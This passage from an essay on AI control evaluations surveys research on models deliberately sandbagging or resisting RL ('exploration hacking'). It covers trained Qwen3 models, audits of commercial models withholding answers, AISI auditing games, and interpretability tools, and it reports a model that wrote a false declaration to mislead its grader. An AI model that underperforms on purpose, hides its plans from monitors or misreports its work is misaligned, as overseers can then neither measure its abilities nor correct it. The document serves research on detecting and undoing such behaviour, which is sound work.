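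Jang and colleagues also found resistance harder to produce on the two coding benchmarks than on the multiple-choice questions, and attribute this to the finer-grained rewards. An attempt at a coding task can pass some tests and fail others, so all eight attempts in a group rarely get the same score. This explanation follows from the formula, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer-grained rewards, because writing a program differs from picking one of four letters in many other ways. Thoroughly trained versions also resisted on the coding tasks, so finer-grained rewards don't rule out resistance.

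A red team can apply the lesson to its own attack tasks, where the score otherwise depends only on whether the simulated harm succeeds. It can give partial credit for intermediate steps, such as completing part of the task without a monitor noticing. But because people choose which steps earn credit, they may steer training towards the human way of doing the task, and away from the model's own method if that method skips those steps. A sensible compromise would be to run RL with and without partial credit and keep the better result.

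Varied text is poor evidence that a model is exploring. On BigCodeBench, the trained versions wrote more varied answers than the unmodified model, and their attempts at a single problem overlapped less. But GRPO learns from differences in reward, so it learns nothing from eight failures that all earn the same reward, however different their wording. A red team can therefore log the share of groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. A high share means the run was a weak test, but it doesn't prove resistance, because a task that is too hard also produces a high share.

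These results all come from one family of models, much smaller than leading models, and one implementation of GRPO. *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking*, an earlier essay by the same group, suggests that GRPO may be easier to resist than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method. GRPO compares each attempt with a baseline taken from its group, so a model that fails every attempt lowers the standard for each one. PPO compares each attempt with a separately trained prediction of the reward. Jang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, and the difference may be small, because PPO's prediction would also adapt to a model that always failed and neither method can reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

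*Exploration Hacking* also trained the resistance into its models, and reports that making it reliable and selective took careful design and extensive iteration. The selectivity was still imperfect, because one version lost some of its general mathematical ability. So the experiments show that resistance can survive RL once it exists, but not that it would arise in ordinary training. An abstract for a workshop version claimed to "empirically establish exploration hacking as a failure mode of RL". The April 2026 paper calls it a "possible failure mode", which fits the evidence better.

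### When a flat curve has another cause

A model can fail to improve under RL without planning to resist. In a September 2026 essay, Brown, Kirch and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, drop the requirement that the model be aware of its training. They identify five stages that must all work for RL to remove any unwanted behaviour. The first two columns of the table follow their account, and the last lists checks a red team could make at each stage.

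| Stage | What has to happen | What a red team can check |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Training includes prompts that bring out the behaviour | The share of relevant prompts in each batch |
| Slips | The model sometimes departs from the behaviour | Whether any attempt does clearly better than the rest |
| Reward | A slip earns a different score | Whether hand-graded good attempts also got high scores |
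| Update | The difference in score changes the model | Whether the model does better when it meets the same prompt again |
| Generalisation | The change carries over to other prompts | Scores on relevant prompts kept out of training |

A model that deliberately holds back will usually do so at the second stage, by making fewer slips. But ordinary faults can cause failures at any of the other stages. A noisy grader may score a good attempt no higher than a bad one. If a task takes 200 actions and the reward comes only at the end, the algorithm may not identify which actions led to it. Some versions of RL limit how far one batch can change the model, so a single rare success has little effect.

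Brown and colleagues came to this view after a result misled them. They were studying AI debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a judge decides who wins, and had instructed the debaters to answer health questions badly. The bad answers persisted through RL, and the researchers mistook this for successful exploration hacking. In the transcripts, the debaters often gave away what they were doing, the judge penalised them for it, and they followed the instruction less and less as training went on. But they improved more slowly than debaters without the instruction.

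The fault was in the last stage. Without the instruction, training on health questions improved the debaters' answers to other questions, and vice versa. The instruction stopped progress on either set from carrying over to the other, an effect Brown and colleagues call generalisation splitting. Training included health questions only occasionally, so the debaters improved on them very slowly. Changing the mix of questions gradually removed the bad behaviour.

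A common shortcut for red teams that don't want to run much RL on the dangerous task itself is to train on similar harmless tasks, hoping that the gains will transfer. This may fail if the model treats the two kinds of task differently, even if it makes many mistakes when holding back its performance. It is safer to include the dangerous task, or a close simulation of it, often enough that the run doesn't depend on transfer.

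Going through the stages in order also helps with a model whose reasoning nobody can read, because most of the checks use prompts and scores. The checks take a lot of work, though. Brown and colleagues say it took them a long time to find the cause, even though they had specified the unwanted behaviour and controlled the training mix. They didn't yet have the framework, but a red team facing a real model would have the added difficulty of not knowing which behaviour to look for.

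### Would leading models do this by themselves?

Jang and colleagues also tested commercial models that nobody had trained to resist. They told each model that it was in RL training, without actually training it, and watched how it answered. At the minimal level of information, they told the model only that training would reinforce high-scoring answers. At the partial level, they also prompted it to think carefully about what this implied. At the full level, they told it outright that it should underperform on certain topics to protect its values.

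Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted most of the responses by the motive in their written reasoning. It counted a deliberately wrong answer as exploration hacking only if the motive was to avoid a change to the tested model's weights. It put responses that held back information because it seemed dangerous in a separate category. The table gives average rates of exploration hacking across the tested models.

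| Test | Minimal | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions, information in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| Virology questions, information in the prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Choosing a safety filter, while playing a character hostile to AI safety rules | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Virology questions, information in files | 17.9% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

In the first three rows, exploration hacking was rare unless the prompt supplied the strategy. Accuracy fell most at the full level, by about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model that underperforms when told to is at least partly following instructions, so these figures are better evidence of what the models can do than of what they are inclined to do. In the safety-filter test, Gemini 3.0 Pro sometimes said openly that it was playing a role. Describing the character at greater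 length and in more detail backfired, because more models said they didn't believe they were in training.

The last row is more troubling. In these tests, the models got a neutral prompt and could read files in a simulated workplace, some of which described the training. Jang and colleagues tested 12 models 20 times at each level, so 17.9% means 43 cases out of 240, and 23.3% means 56. They describe these rates as somewhat higher than those in the prompt-based tests and suggest that models may engage more readily with information they find for themselves. On the virology questions the gap looks much wider, at 17.9% against zero with minimal information. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the source of the information may not fully explain the gap.

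The average also obscures large differences between models. With minimal information, Claude Sonnet 4 showed exploration hacking in 80% of its trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was between 40% and 85%, depending on the level. Those two models must account for more than half of the 43 cases, so the other ten had a combined rate of less than 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge in this test, so a different judge should check the high rate it gave itself. Individual rates are rough because each model had only 20 trials at each level.

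Jang and colleagues then counted how often each model read the files, reasoned strategically about them, and acted on that reasoning. At the full level, Claude Opus 4.5 read the files in 65% of its trials and reasoned strategically in 45% (nine trials), but deliberately underperformed in only 5% (one trial). Many of the other models also thought about the training context without deliberately underperforming. Jang and colleagues therefore conclude that the bottleneck is the fourth of their five components, the inclination to act.

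The arithmetic of GRPO shows why occasional action wouldn't be enough. Suppose a model could answer a question correctly whenever it tried, and held back on each attempt independently. For the group to give no signal, it would have to hold back on all eight attempts:

| Share of attempts on which the model holds back | Chance that all eight are withheld |
|---|---|
| 18% | About one in a million |
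| 85% | 27% |
| 99% | 92% |

If a model held back 18% of the time, close to the average in the file experiment, nearly every group would contain honest successes, and RL would quickly reinforce them. Even at 85%, the highest rate that Jang and colleagues report for any model, about 73% of groups would contain at least one. The calculation is less reassuring if a model always holds back on certain questions and never on others, because the average can then be low even though RL has no honest successes to reinforce on those questions. A red team that repeats the audit should therefore ask each question many times and look at the rate for each question as well as the overall rate.

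Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking "a real but currently manageable risk" in a summary for general readers, published with the conference version of *Exploration Hacking*. The audit partly supports "currently", but it covers only models that came out before GPT-6 Astra. It also counts exploration hacking only when a model writes down its motive. A model that held back without saying so would seem to have made an honest mistake, so the reported rates are closer to a lower limit. And if models rarely act on the thoughts about training that they write down, that doesn't show how often they would act on unwritten ones.

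The same limit applies to the trained versions of Qwen3-14B, which planned their underperformance in their chain of thought. That made them easy to detect, and Jang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly undid the resistance. But they warn that later models may reason in internal representations or learn to underperform strategically without putting the plan into words, and that reading the reasoning would then no longer be enough.

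A red team could still see some signs of resistance without reading the model's reasoning. It could compare the model's reward curve with a control's, track the share of groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, and check whether the model improves in one context but not another. Equal rewards would be harder to interpret, because a latent reasoner's attempts may share the same hidden reasoning, so all eight attempts in a group could fail in the same way even when the model is trying. The red team would need to know how often this happens on harmless tasks of similar difficulty before treating a high share of equal-reward groups on the dangerous task as suspicious.

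## Detecting and undoing deliberate underperformance

A red team that suspects a model of deliberately underperforming can try to prove it, or can try to elicit the missing performance without finding out why it is missing. For a control evaluation, eliciting the performance matters more. If a model that scores 10% could have scored 25%, the developer has to plan for 25%, whether the shortfall came from a hidden strategy, a bad prompt or a habit left over from training.

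Sandbagging is also harder to prove than to undo, because a detection method must avoid flagging harmless models, while a method that only raises scores can raise theirs too. In Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris doubt that developers will get conclusive evidence of sandbagging or be able to do much with it, so they treat training as the main countermeasure. Taylor and colleagues lean the same way after their experiments, but they still want better detection because developers need to know whether models are scheming at all and whether attempts to elicit full performance have worked.

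### Monitors that read the reasoning, or only the output

The simplest test is to have another AI model look at the attempts. Jang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate attempts from 0 (a genuine try) to 1 (highly suspicious). It rated the versions of Qwen3-14B that they had trained to resist RL, and smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, that did badly because they couldn't do better. This is the right comparison for a red team, which already knows that the model failed and needs to know whether it could have succeeded.

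A monitor that could read the chain of thought reliably distinguished the resisting model from honest models with similar accuracy. The chain of thought can state the intent outright, as in one published attempt where the model begins by saying it will underperform and then lists the mistakes it plans to make. A second monitor was given only the model's output, which on BigCodeBench was the code and a short justification. It also distinguished the two groups, giving the resisting model much higher suspicion scores. On WMDP-Bio, the output-only monitor was reliable only when its instructions described what to look for.

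An output-only monitor works the same way whether or not the reasoning is readable, but it depends on the model failing in ways an honest model wouldn't. The resisting versions of Qwen3-14B planned their mistakes in words before making them, which left traces in the code. AISI tested what happens when the failures look natural.

### The AISI auditing games

In an auditing game, one team prepares a set of models and another team has to find out which are hiding something. Taylor and colleagues call these the red and blue teams. "Builders" and "auditors" are clearer names here, because the red team in a control evaluation would be doing the blue team's job.

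The builders prepared five models for the main game. Two were Cedar and Oak, the sandbagging models described earlier. The other three were harmless, but the builders could give them odd habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

The auditors, a team of three or four, saw results on up to five tests covering reasoning, coding, science questions, computer security exercises and tic-tac-toe. They had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which they couldn't train the models, and 80 for a second, in which they could train on up to 16 correct demonstrations. They also had one known harmless model for comparison, Llama 3.1 8B itself. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model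 and no more than 50% to each harmless one, and back their accusations with evidence that a referee could follow.

| Model | What it really did | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on security exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
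| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have averaged two and a half correct per phase. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities because the rules rewarded extreme answers, but that doesn't explain why the auditors so often judged the wrong answer more likely.

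The auditors' most instructive mistake was about Yew. They were 95% sure that it was sandbagging, although it behaved like the model they were using as their standard of honesty. They expected a bigger model to be more capable, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate. An AI agent they used to read transcripts made similar errors. For example, it found Baobab suspicious partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to half.

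The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Prompting misled them because irrelevant prompts raised the scores of harmless models too. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the auditors couldn't use the trusted model to judge how much of a rise was normal. Tests of the models' internal states did pick out Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust these tests enough to rely on them.

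Training on a single demonstration was the most useful method. It exposed Cedar and helped to clear Maple. But it also raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 percentage points, so the auditors kept accusing Baobab, and it raised the trusted model's score by 10 points on part of the reasoning test. On tic-tac-toe, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to copy the winning moves. The auditors ran out of time before they could train Oak on the security exercises, the only place where it underperformed, and they never trained Yew.

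False alarms make detection unreliable when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 3 models in 60 are sandbagging, and a test catches all three but also flags a third of the other 57. Of the 22 models it flags, 19 are not sandbagging. A red team that only wants a realistic score doesn't have this problem. If training adds 10 points to Baobab's score, the red team can report the higher score without determining why the original score was lower.

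The auditors did better in an easier practice game, where the harmless models had no quirks. In 40 person-hours, they caught one of two sandbagging models, grew moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three harmless ones. Much of the difficulty in the main game therefore came from harmless models with quirks, and commercial models also have many quirks.

The builders trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about it in words. Taylor and colleagues chose this design with future systems in mind and consider it too pessimistic for current ones. The games are therefore a fair indication of how well detection would work when reasoning cannot be read, though ten models and one team of auditors are too small a sample to estimate an error rate.

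### Adding noise to the weights

Weight noising means making small random changes to a model's weights and checking whether its score goes up. Damage should generally make an honest model worse. If a model is holding back, however, the damage may disrupt whatever makes it hold back before it destroys the ability underneath. Jang and colleagues changed each weight θ as follows:

θ′ = θ + ε, where ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

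They raised the noise level σ from 0 to 0.03 in steps of 0.001 and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. On BigCodeBench, accuracy in ordinary contexts fell steadily as the noise increased. In the context where the model held back, accuracy rose until σ reached about 0.02, and then both scores fell towards zero.

On WMDP-Bio there was no such rise. The two scores stayed close at low noise, then the score in the targeted context collapsed at about 0.025, while the other did not collapse until about 0.035. Jang and colleagues also count the earlier collapse as a sign of resistance. This weakens their test, because accepting either a rise or an early fall as evidence makes a false positive more likely. An early collapse also recovers none of the hidden ability.

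The set-up probably helped the method too. Jang and colleagues added noise only to the adapter, a small set of extra weights that stored the changes from fine-tuning. The resistance had come from fine-tuning, so the adapter was where it was likely to be. A red team with an ordinary commercial model wouldn't know where to look and would have to disturb much more of the network.

Taylor and colleagues tried a similar technique, which they call fuzzing, after their game had ended. They measured its effect with an improvement ratio:

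ξ = (best accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise)

The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging and 1.038 where the models were performing normally. A model that starts at 40% would rise to 43.8% with the first ratio and 41.5% with the second. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about five points, more than twice the difference between those results. The ratio also tends to exceed 1 for any model, because the evaluator keeps the best of many noisy results. Models that the researchers had merely told to underperform had much higher ratios, around 2, so the method seems to work best on the shallowest kind of sandbagging.

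Weight noising needs only a way to score attempts, so it can be used without readable reasoning or examples of success. It takes many runs, which becomes expensive when each attempt is a long task. Redwood Research calls it cheap and reasonable to try but reports negative early results.

### Training on good examples

Jang and colleagues also tried to undo the resistance with SFT. For WMDP-Bio, they used 2,560 examples of proper use of the model's search tool and added the tag that triggered underperformance to a random half of them. After ten training steps, accuracy with the tag had risen from 80% to 98%. Scores on the separate virology questions recovered within 60 steps.

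On BigCodeBench, Jang and colleagues took the examples from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and kept only its better attempts. The lightly trained version recovered in about 80 steps, and the thoroughly trained one, on which RL had failed, recovered in about 100. Both then performed as well in the targeted context as in ordinary ones. A weaker model can therefore supply useful examples, as long as a program can pick out the attempts that worked.

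Jang and colleagues call their results on detection and recovery "encouraging but expected". Their models reasoned openly about underperforming, so the monitor could read that reasoning. Narrow fine-tuning had produced the resistance, and such changes are easy to disturb with noise or reverse with more fine-tuning. Ten steps of fine-tuning might not remove resistance that had developed over the whole of a model's training.

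Two further details limit how far the WMDP-Bio result generalizes. The researchers knew which tag triggered the behaviour and could put it in the training data, but a real red team would have to guess it. The unmodified model also reached 98% only after RL had taught it to search better, so part of the 18-point gain may be new skill.

Jang and colleagues describe SFT on complete examples as a sense check and acknowledge that a red team may not have such examples for the tasks it cares about. A further problem with latent reasoning is that nobody can write out the reasoning part of an example.

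### Substitutes when nobody can imitate the reasoning

*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* compares three ways around this. The researchers told gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to give wrong answers to olympiad maths problems and do its best on everything else. They tried to recover its mathematical ability by training it on answers from gpt-4.1-nano, a weaker model they trusted. Gpt-oss-20b reasons in readable text, but two of the methods would not require understanding it.

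One method pairs the model's own reasoning with the trusted model's answer and trains only on the answer. This made the model worse at maths, even when it was not instructed to fail, because the reasoning and the answer often disagreed. In one coding problem, the model planned to build a table of prime numbers in advance, but the trusted model's answer did not use one. Removing the mismatched pairs prevented most of the damage, and having the model reason for longer increased it. If the reasoning were latent, nobody could read it to tell which pairs to remove.

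Another method uses RL to reward reasoning that makes a good answer more likely:

reward = ln p(good answer | question, the model's own reasoning)

Calculating this doesn't require reading the reasoning. The method recovered almost the full performance when the good answers came from an honest copy of the same model working on the same olympiad problems, but a red team facing a real sandbagging model wouldn't have an honest copy. The method failed when the answers came from the trusted model. Even under good conditions, the results varied so much that the researchers ran each version three times.

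The third method leaves the reasoning blank and trains on the answers alone. It looked the most promising, and it recovered a large part of the hidden ability even though the training examples were coding problems or ordinary chat. But it worked because training had made the model worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to fail at maths. Training the model to ignore a request for pirate-style comments in code worked about as well as training it to ignore a request to sandbag. The method therefore wouldn't help with a model that sandbags without being told to.

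Training with blank reasoning also leaves an obvious difference between training and testing. A model could perform well when its reasoning is blank and underperform when it is allowed to reason. The researchers built a model to do this, and the training removed the behaviour, but they don't regard that as proof that the training would work on a more determined model.

Greenblatt speculates about some other possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025). If a model first learned its latent reasoning by predicting human text, ordinary SFT on human examples might still shape that reasoning. Training a model to copy another model's internal vectors directly would probably hurt performance, since the two may think differently. Greenblatt suggests instead requiring only that a small extra computation can predict the other model's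 vectors from those of the trained model.

### Editing attempts and pooling models

People often can't demonstrate a long task from start to finish, but they may be able to improve one step of it. Greenblatt's notes extend the step-by-step correction of written reasoning, described earlier, to the model's actions. People would make small edits to the model's attempt and train it on the result, or grade each part of the attempt separately.

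Most of an edited attempt is the model's own work, which is an advantage because a model may be able to recognise a wholly human example and learn to perform well only on tasks that come with such examples. With latent reasoning, people can still edit the model's actions but not the thoughts between them, and they can edit an action only if they can see a better one. Greenblatt lists as an open question whether editing works even for today's reasoning models, whose written thinking may already be too unlike a person's.

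Pooling several models doesn't require a person to know the better move. Different models attempt the same tasks, and all of them then train on the best attempt that any of them produced. A model that avoids a good approach is protected only if every other model avoids it as well. Suppose each of five models independently has a 30% chance of trying a particular approach at some point in the run. The chance that at least one of them tries it is:

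1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Models from one developer share much of their training, so their choices won't be independent and the real figure would be lower. Redwood Research expects pooling to help most where many approaches look equally good and each model has settled on one, and much less where all the models can tell which approach they would want to hide. Nobody has yet published a test of pooling on models that resist.

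The pool can include weaker models that the red team trusts, if they get enough attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64, and a scoring program can pick out a successful attempt for training. Pooling works on actions and answers, so latent reasoning doesn't in itself prevent it. But pooling may teach the model being trained something it couldn't do before, which would make r too high.

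### Changing details that shouldn't matter

A red team can also look for resistance by changing parts of the prompt that don't affect the task's difficulty. Redwood Research gives the example of relabelling safety research as capabilities research, or the reverse. If performance changes a great deal, something other than ability is affecting it. A score far below the model's results on similar tasks, or below those of smaller models in the same series, is suspicious for the same reason.

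This would have exposed the BigCodeBench model that held back only in the targeted context, if the red team had varied the feature that triggered it, but it wouldn't expose a model that holds back in every context. The auditing games also showed how far irrelevant changes can move an honest model's score, so the red team would first have to measure how much such changes normally move scores on tasks the model has no reason to fail. When the red team finds a prompt that brings out better performance, it can use that prompt from then on.

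### Whether a few corrections spread

People can't demonstrate good behaviour, or produce it by editing, if they wouldn't recognise it as good. In those cases, a red team has to hope that training on easier or related tasks will carry over. It could start with problems on which the model already tries and gradually make them harder. It could also plant errors in work and train the model to report them, hoping that the model will then report errors that no person has noticed.

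Greenblatt argues that this might work through what he calls a cascade. Reinforcing one good action that the model had been avoiding may slightly weaken its general tendency to avoid good actions. The model then tries other actions it had been holding back, RL reinforces those, and the tendency weakens further. To resist this, a model would have to give up some of its underperformance while protecting the rest, and decide again after every update which behaviour to protect. All the models in a pool would have to agree on that decision each time. If cascades are strong, a few human corrections could eventually draw out abilities well beyond human ones.

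The evidence for this is mixed. In the earlier experiments on password-locked models, RL needed a moderate number of attempts rather than just a few, which Greenblatt reads as some evidence against a fast cascade. Training on a few middling examples produced at most a small, inconsistent overshoot. He adds that those models probably didn't understand that they were holding back.

Training on other tasks helped Cedar but not Oak. When Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar on one worked science question, its score rose by 17 percentage points on the security exercises and 41 on tic-tac-toe. Oak's result fits the idea that this training works by weakening avoidance, because Oak already performed honestly on the other tasks and had no avoidance there to weaken. The olympiad experiment is also consistent with this idea, since plain training on other tasks didn't recover the model's ability when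 the instruction to fail appeared only in the test.

For Stastny and Shlegeris, the uncertainty is whether the training changes a general tendency to sandbag or only the model's choice about one kind of input. To protect the general tendency, a model would have to recognise, within a single pass through the network, whether an input was the sort that people could supply good examples for. This is hard for a model that can do little thinking before it writes, but less so for one with a long hidden chain of computation. Redwood Research expects neuralese to make exploration hacking much harder to solve.

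They also distinguish two cases that look alike from outside. A model that doesn't yet know what would work will find it hard to avoid success, because it may stumble on a good action at any time. Resistance is easiest for a model that already knows exactly which action to avoid and would otherwise do nothing close to it. For example, a model might have learned of an unreported software flaw from its training data and never mentioned it. The competitiveness assumption is mostly about this second case, because m depends on what the model could already do on its own.

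### What is left without readable reasoning or examples

| Countermeasure | Does it need readable reasoning? | Does it need examples of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads the reasoning | Yes | No |
| Output-only monitor | No | No, but it needs honest models for comparison |
| Weight noising | No | No, but it needs a score |
| SFT on complete attempts | Yes | Yes |
| SFT on answers with the reasoning left blank | No | Yes, at least on related tasks |
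| Edits to attempts | Only for edits to the reasoning | Yes, for single steps |
| Changed prompts | No | No |
| Pooling several models | No | No, but one of the models has to succeed, and the red team needs a score |
| Training on easier or related tasks | No, if it uses only answers or scores | Only on those tasks, and RL can do without |

When a model's reasoning cannot be read and nobody can demonstrate success on the task, a red team can still monitor outputs, change prompts, add noise, pool models and train on related tasks. Monitoring outputs can raise suspicion but does not raise the score. The other four methods can raise r, but none has done so reliably. Changing prompts and training on related tasks failed against models whose underperformance was better hidden, noise made only a small average difference to Cedar and Oak, and pooling is untested. If the red team also lacks a reliable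 score, it cannot use noise, pooling or RL on the task. A low result after all these methods does not rule out that the model can produce a better strategy and is withholding it.

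## Looking for strategies the model holds but does not state

If training doesn't bring out a better strategy, a red team can look for one inside the model. Several new tools turn a model's internal states into words and might reveal ideas that never appear in its written reasoning. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra have already included simulated attacks that succeeded with no written reasoning.

### Three ways a strategy can go unstated

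The instructions for one training task forbade macros, a kind of shorthand in code. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its output gave no reason for the false line. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the model's internal states into text, which described the line as a way to mislead the grader (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

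Three explanations fit the output. The model may have considered the trick and left it out of what it wrote, which is easier for a model with good control over its written reasoning. It may have worked out the trick entirely in its internal states. Or it may have acted out of habit, without planning anything, because lines like this had earned high scores before.

Changing the circumstances can help distinguish a plan from a habit. Suppose the researchers tell the model that graders now check for macros themselves and deduct marks for false declarations. A model that planned to mislead the grader should drop the line, while a model acting on habit will probably keep adding it. If the model still adds the line only when it would help, even with written reasoning turned off, then it can carry out the plan without writing it down.

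| Explanation | If the old action no longer serves the goal | If the model can't write out its reasoning | What internal readings might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered but left out of the text | The action changes | The strategy may fail, if the text did part of the work | The idea, at points where the text doesn't mention it |
| Worked out internally | The action changes | The strategy still works | Intermediate steps, in the order the model needs them |
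| Habit | The action stays the same | The action stays the same | Nothing, or an idea that has no effect on the action |

These tests are rough, because turning off written reasoning can make a model worse at the whole task, and a plan that training rewards often enough may turn into a habit. Distinguishing plans from habits is still useful to a red team, because a habit involves no plan to read, and the red team can find it only by watching what the model does in many different situations.

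### Turning an internal state into text

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into ordinary English and checks the translation by turning it back into numbers. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of less than 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce:

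loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by RL, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a smaller error between ĥ and h.

The verbalizer produces nonsense at first, because a language model has never met an activation where it expects a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both halves on those descriptions. They measure the quality of the match as the fraction of variance explained:

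FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A system that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The supervised stage typically reached 0.3–0.4, and RL raised this to 0.6–0.8.

Nothing in this training rewards a description for being true or even readable, so the descriptions could become a code that only the two halves can decode. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the match only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

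A good match still doesn't make a description a good explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle worked, and simple classifiers did better at sorting the same activations into categories. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the reconstructor produces the state a model reaches after reading a description. The state a model reaches by reading about a plan may resemble the one it reaches by making a plan, and a good match would not distinguish them.

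The descriptions also contain made-up claims. In one test, the model had read a text about Korean historical records, and the description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors remained about equally common throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. They could establish this only because they could check the descriptions against the text. There is no such record for checking claims about what the model intends, and the error rate for those claims might be quite different.

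Some evidence suggests that the descriptions add to what a reader could get from the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well the open model Qwen3-8B could infer facts about writers, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it saw descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it saw the essay. These inferences could be checked against known answers, though, which usually won't be possible for a strategy for defeating safeguards.

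### Recognising a test without saying so

Anthropic used NLAs to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted the whole transcript as showing recognition if at least one of the 50 descriptions did.

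By this measure, recognition exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of these, the model's output never expressed suspicion of a test. Stated recognition exceeded 5% in only one evaluation, which checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

The 5% threshold comes from ordinary use. Among 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the method flagged two, or 4%, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true background rate could be as high as about 14%, so an evaluation slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The rule that one positive is enough also magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be:

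1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Better support comes from experiments that should change how strongly the model suspects a test. Nobody can observe what the model believes, but the researchers could check whether the readings moved in the expected direction. They pushed the model's internal states towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the readings rose and fell accordingly in all six evaluations. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

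Together, these results are good evidence that the readings respond to a model's unstated recognition that it is being evaluated. The readings don't measure how strong that recognition is. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time, so the figures are best used to compare conditions.

The NLA can miss an idea even when the model has written it down, which is a reason for caution in using it to find hidden strategies. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected recognition less often than the model stated it. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, and the statement took up only a small part of each response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement gave no sign of it.

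In a control evaluation, such readings mainly help the red team interpret a low score. If recognition of being tested rises sharply on the attack task, the red team has more reason to doubt that the score reflects the model's full ability, though a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

### Asking questions about an internal state

An NLA describes whatever it finds, whereas an activation oracle answers a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations from another model as part of a prompt, next to a question in plain English. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the oracle's second layer the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own vector h, scaled to the same length:

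h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received or yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, it predicted the words before or after the point where the activation came from. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only about ten hours on one GPU.

The hardest tests used models trained to keep a secret. In one set, 20 models each gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. In another set, the models followed an extra coded instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best method that only talks to the model on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but did worse on the third.

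A 21% success rate means roughly four answers in five were wrong, and a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that small changes in wording moved scores by about ten points either way. When they asked why a model had given a certain answer, one oracle produced an irrelevant, made-up story about a memorable brand name. An oracle can also guess from the question. If a red team asks whether the model is planning to deceive a monitor, the oracle can produce a plausible "yes" without using the activation. An NLA receives no question, so a mention of deception in its output is stronger evidence.

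An oracle might also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. A red team would gain nothing from such an answer, because it already has the text.

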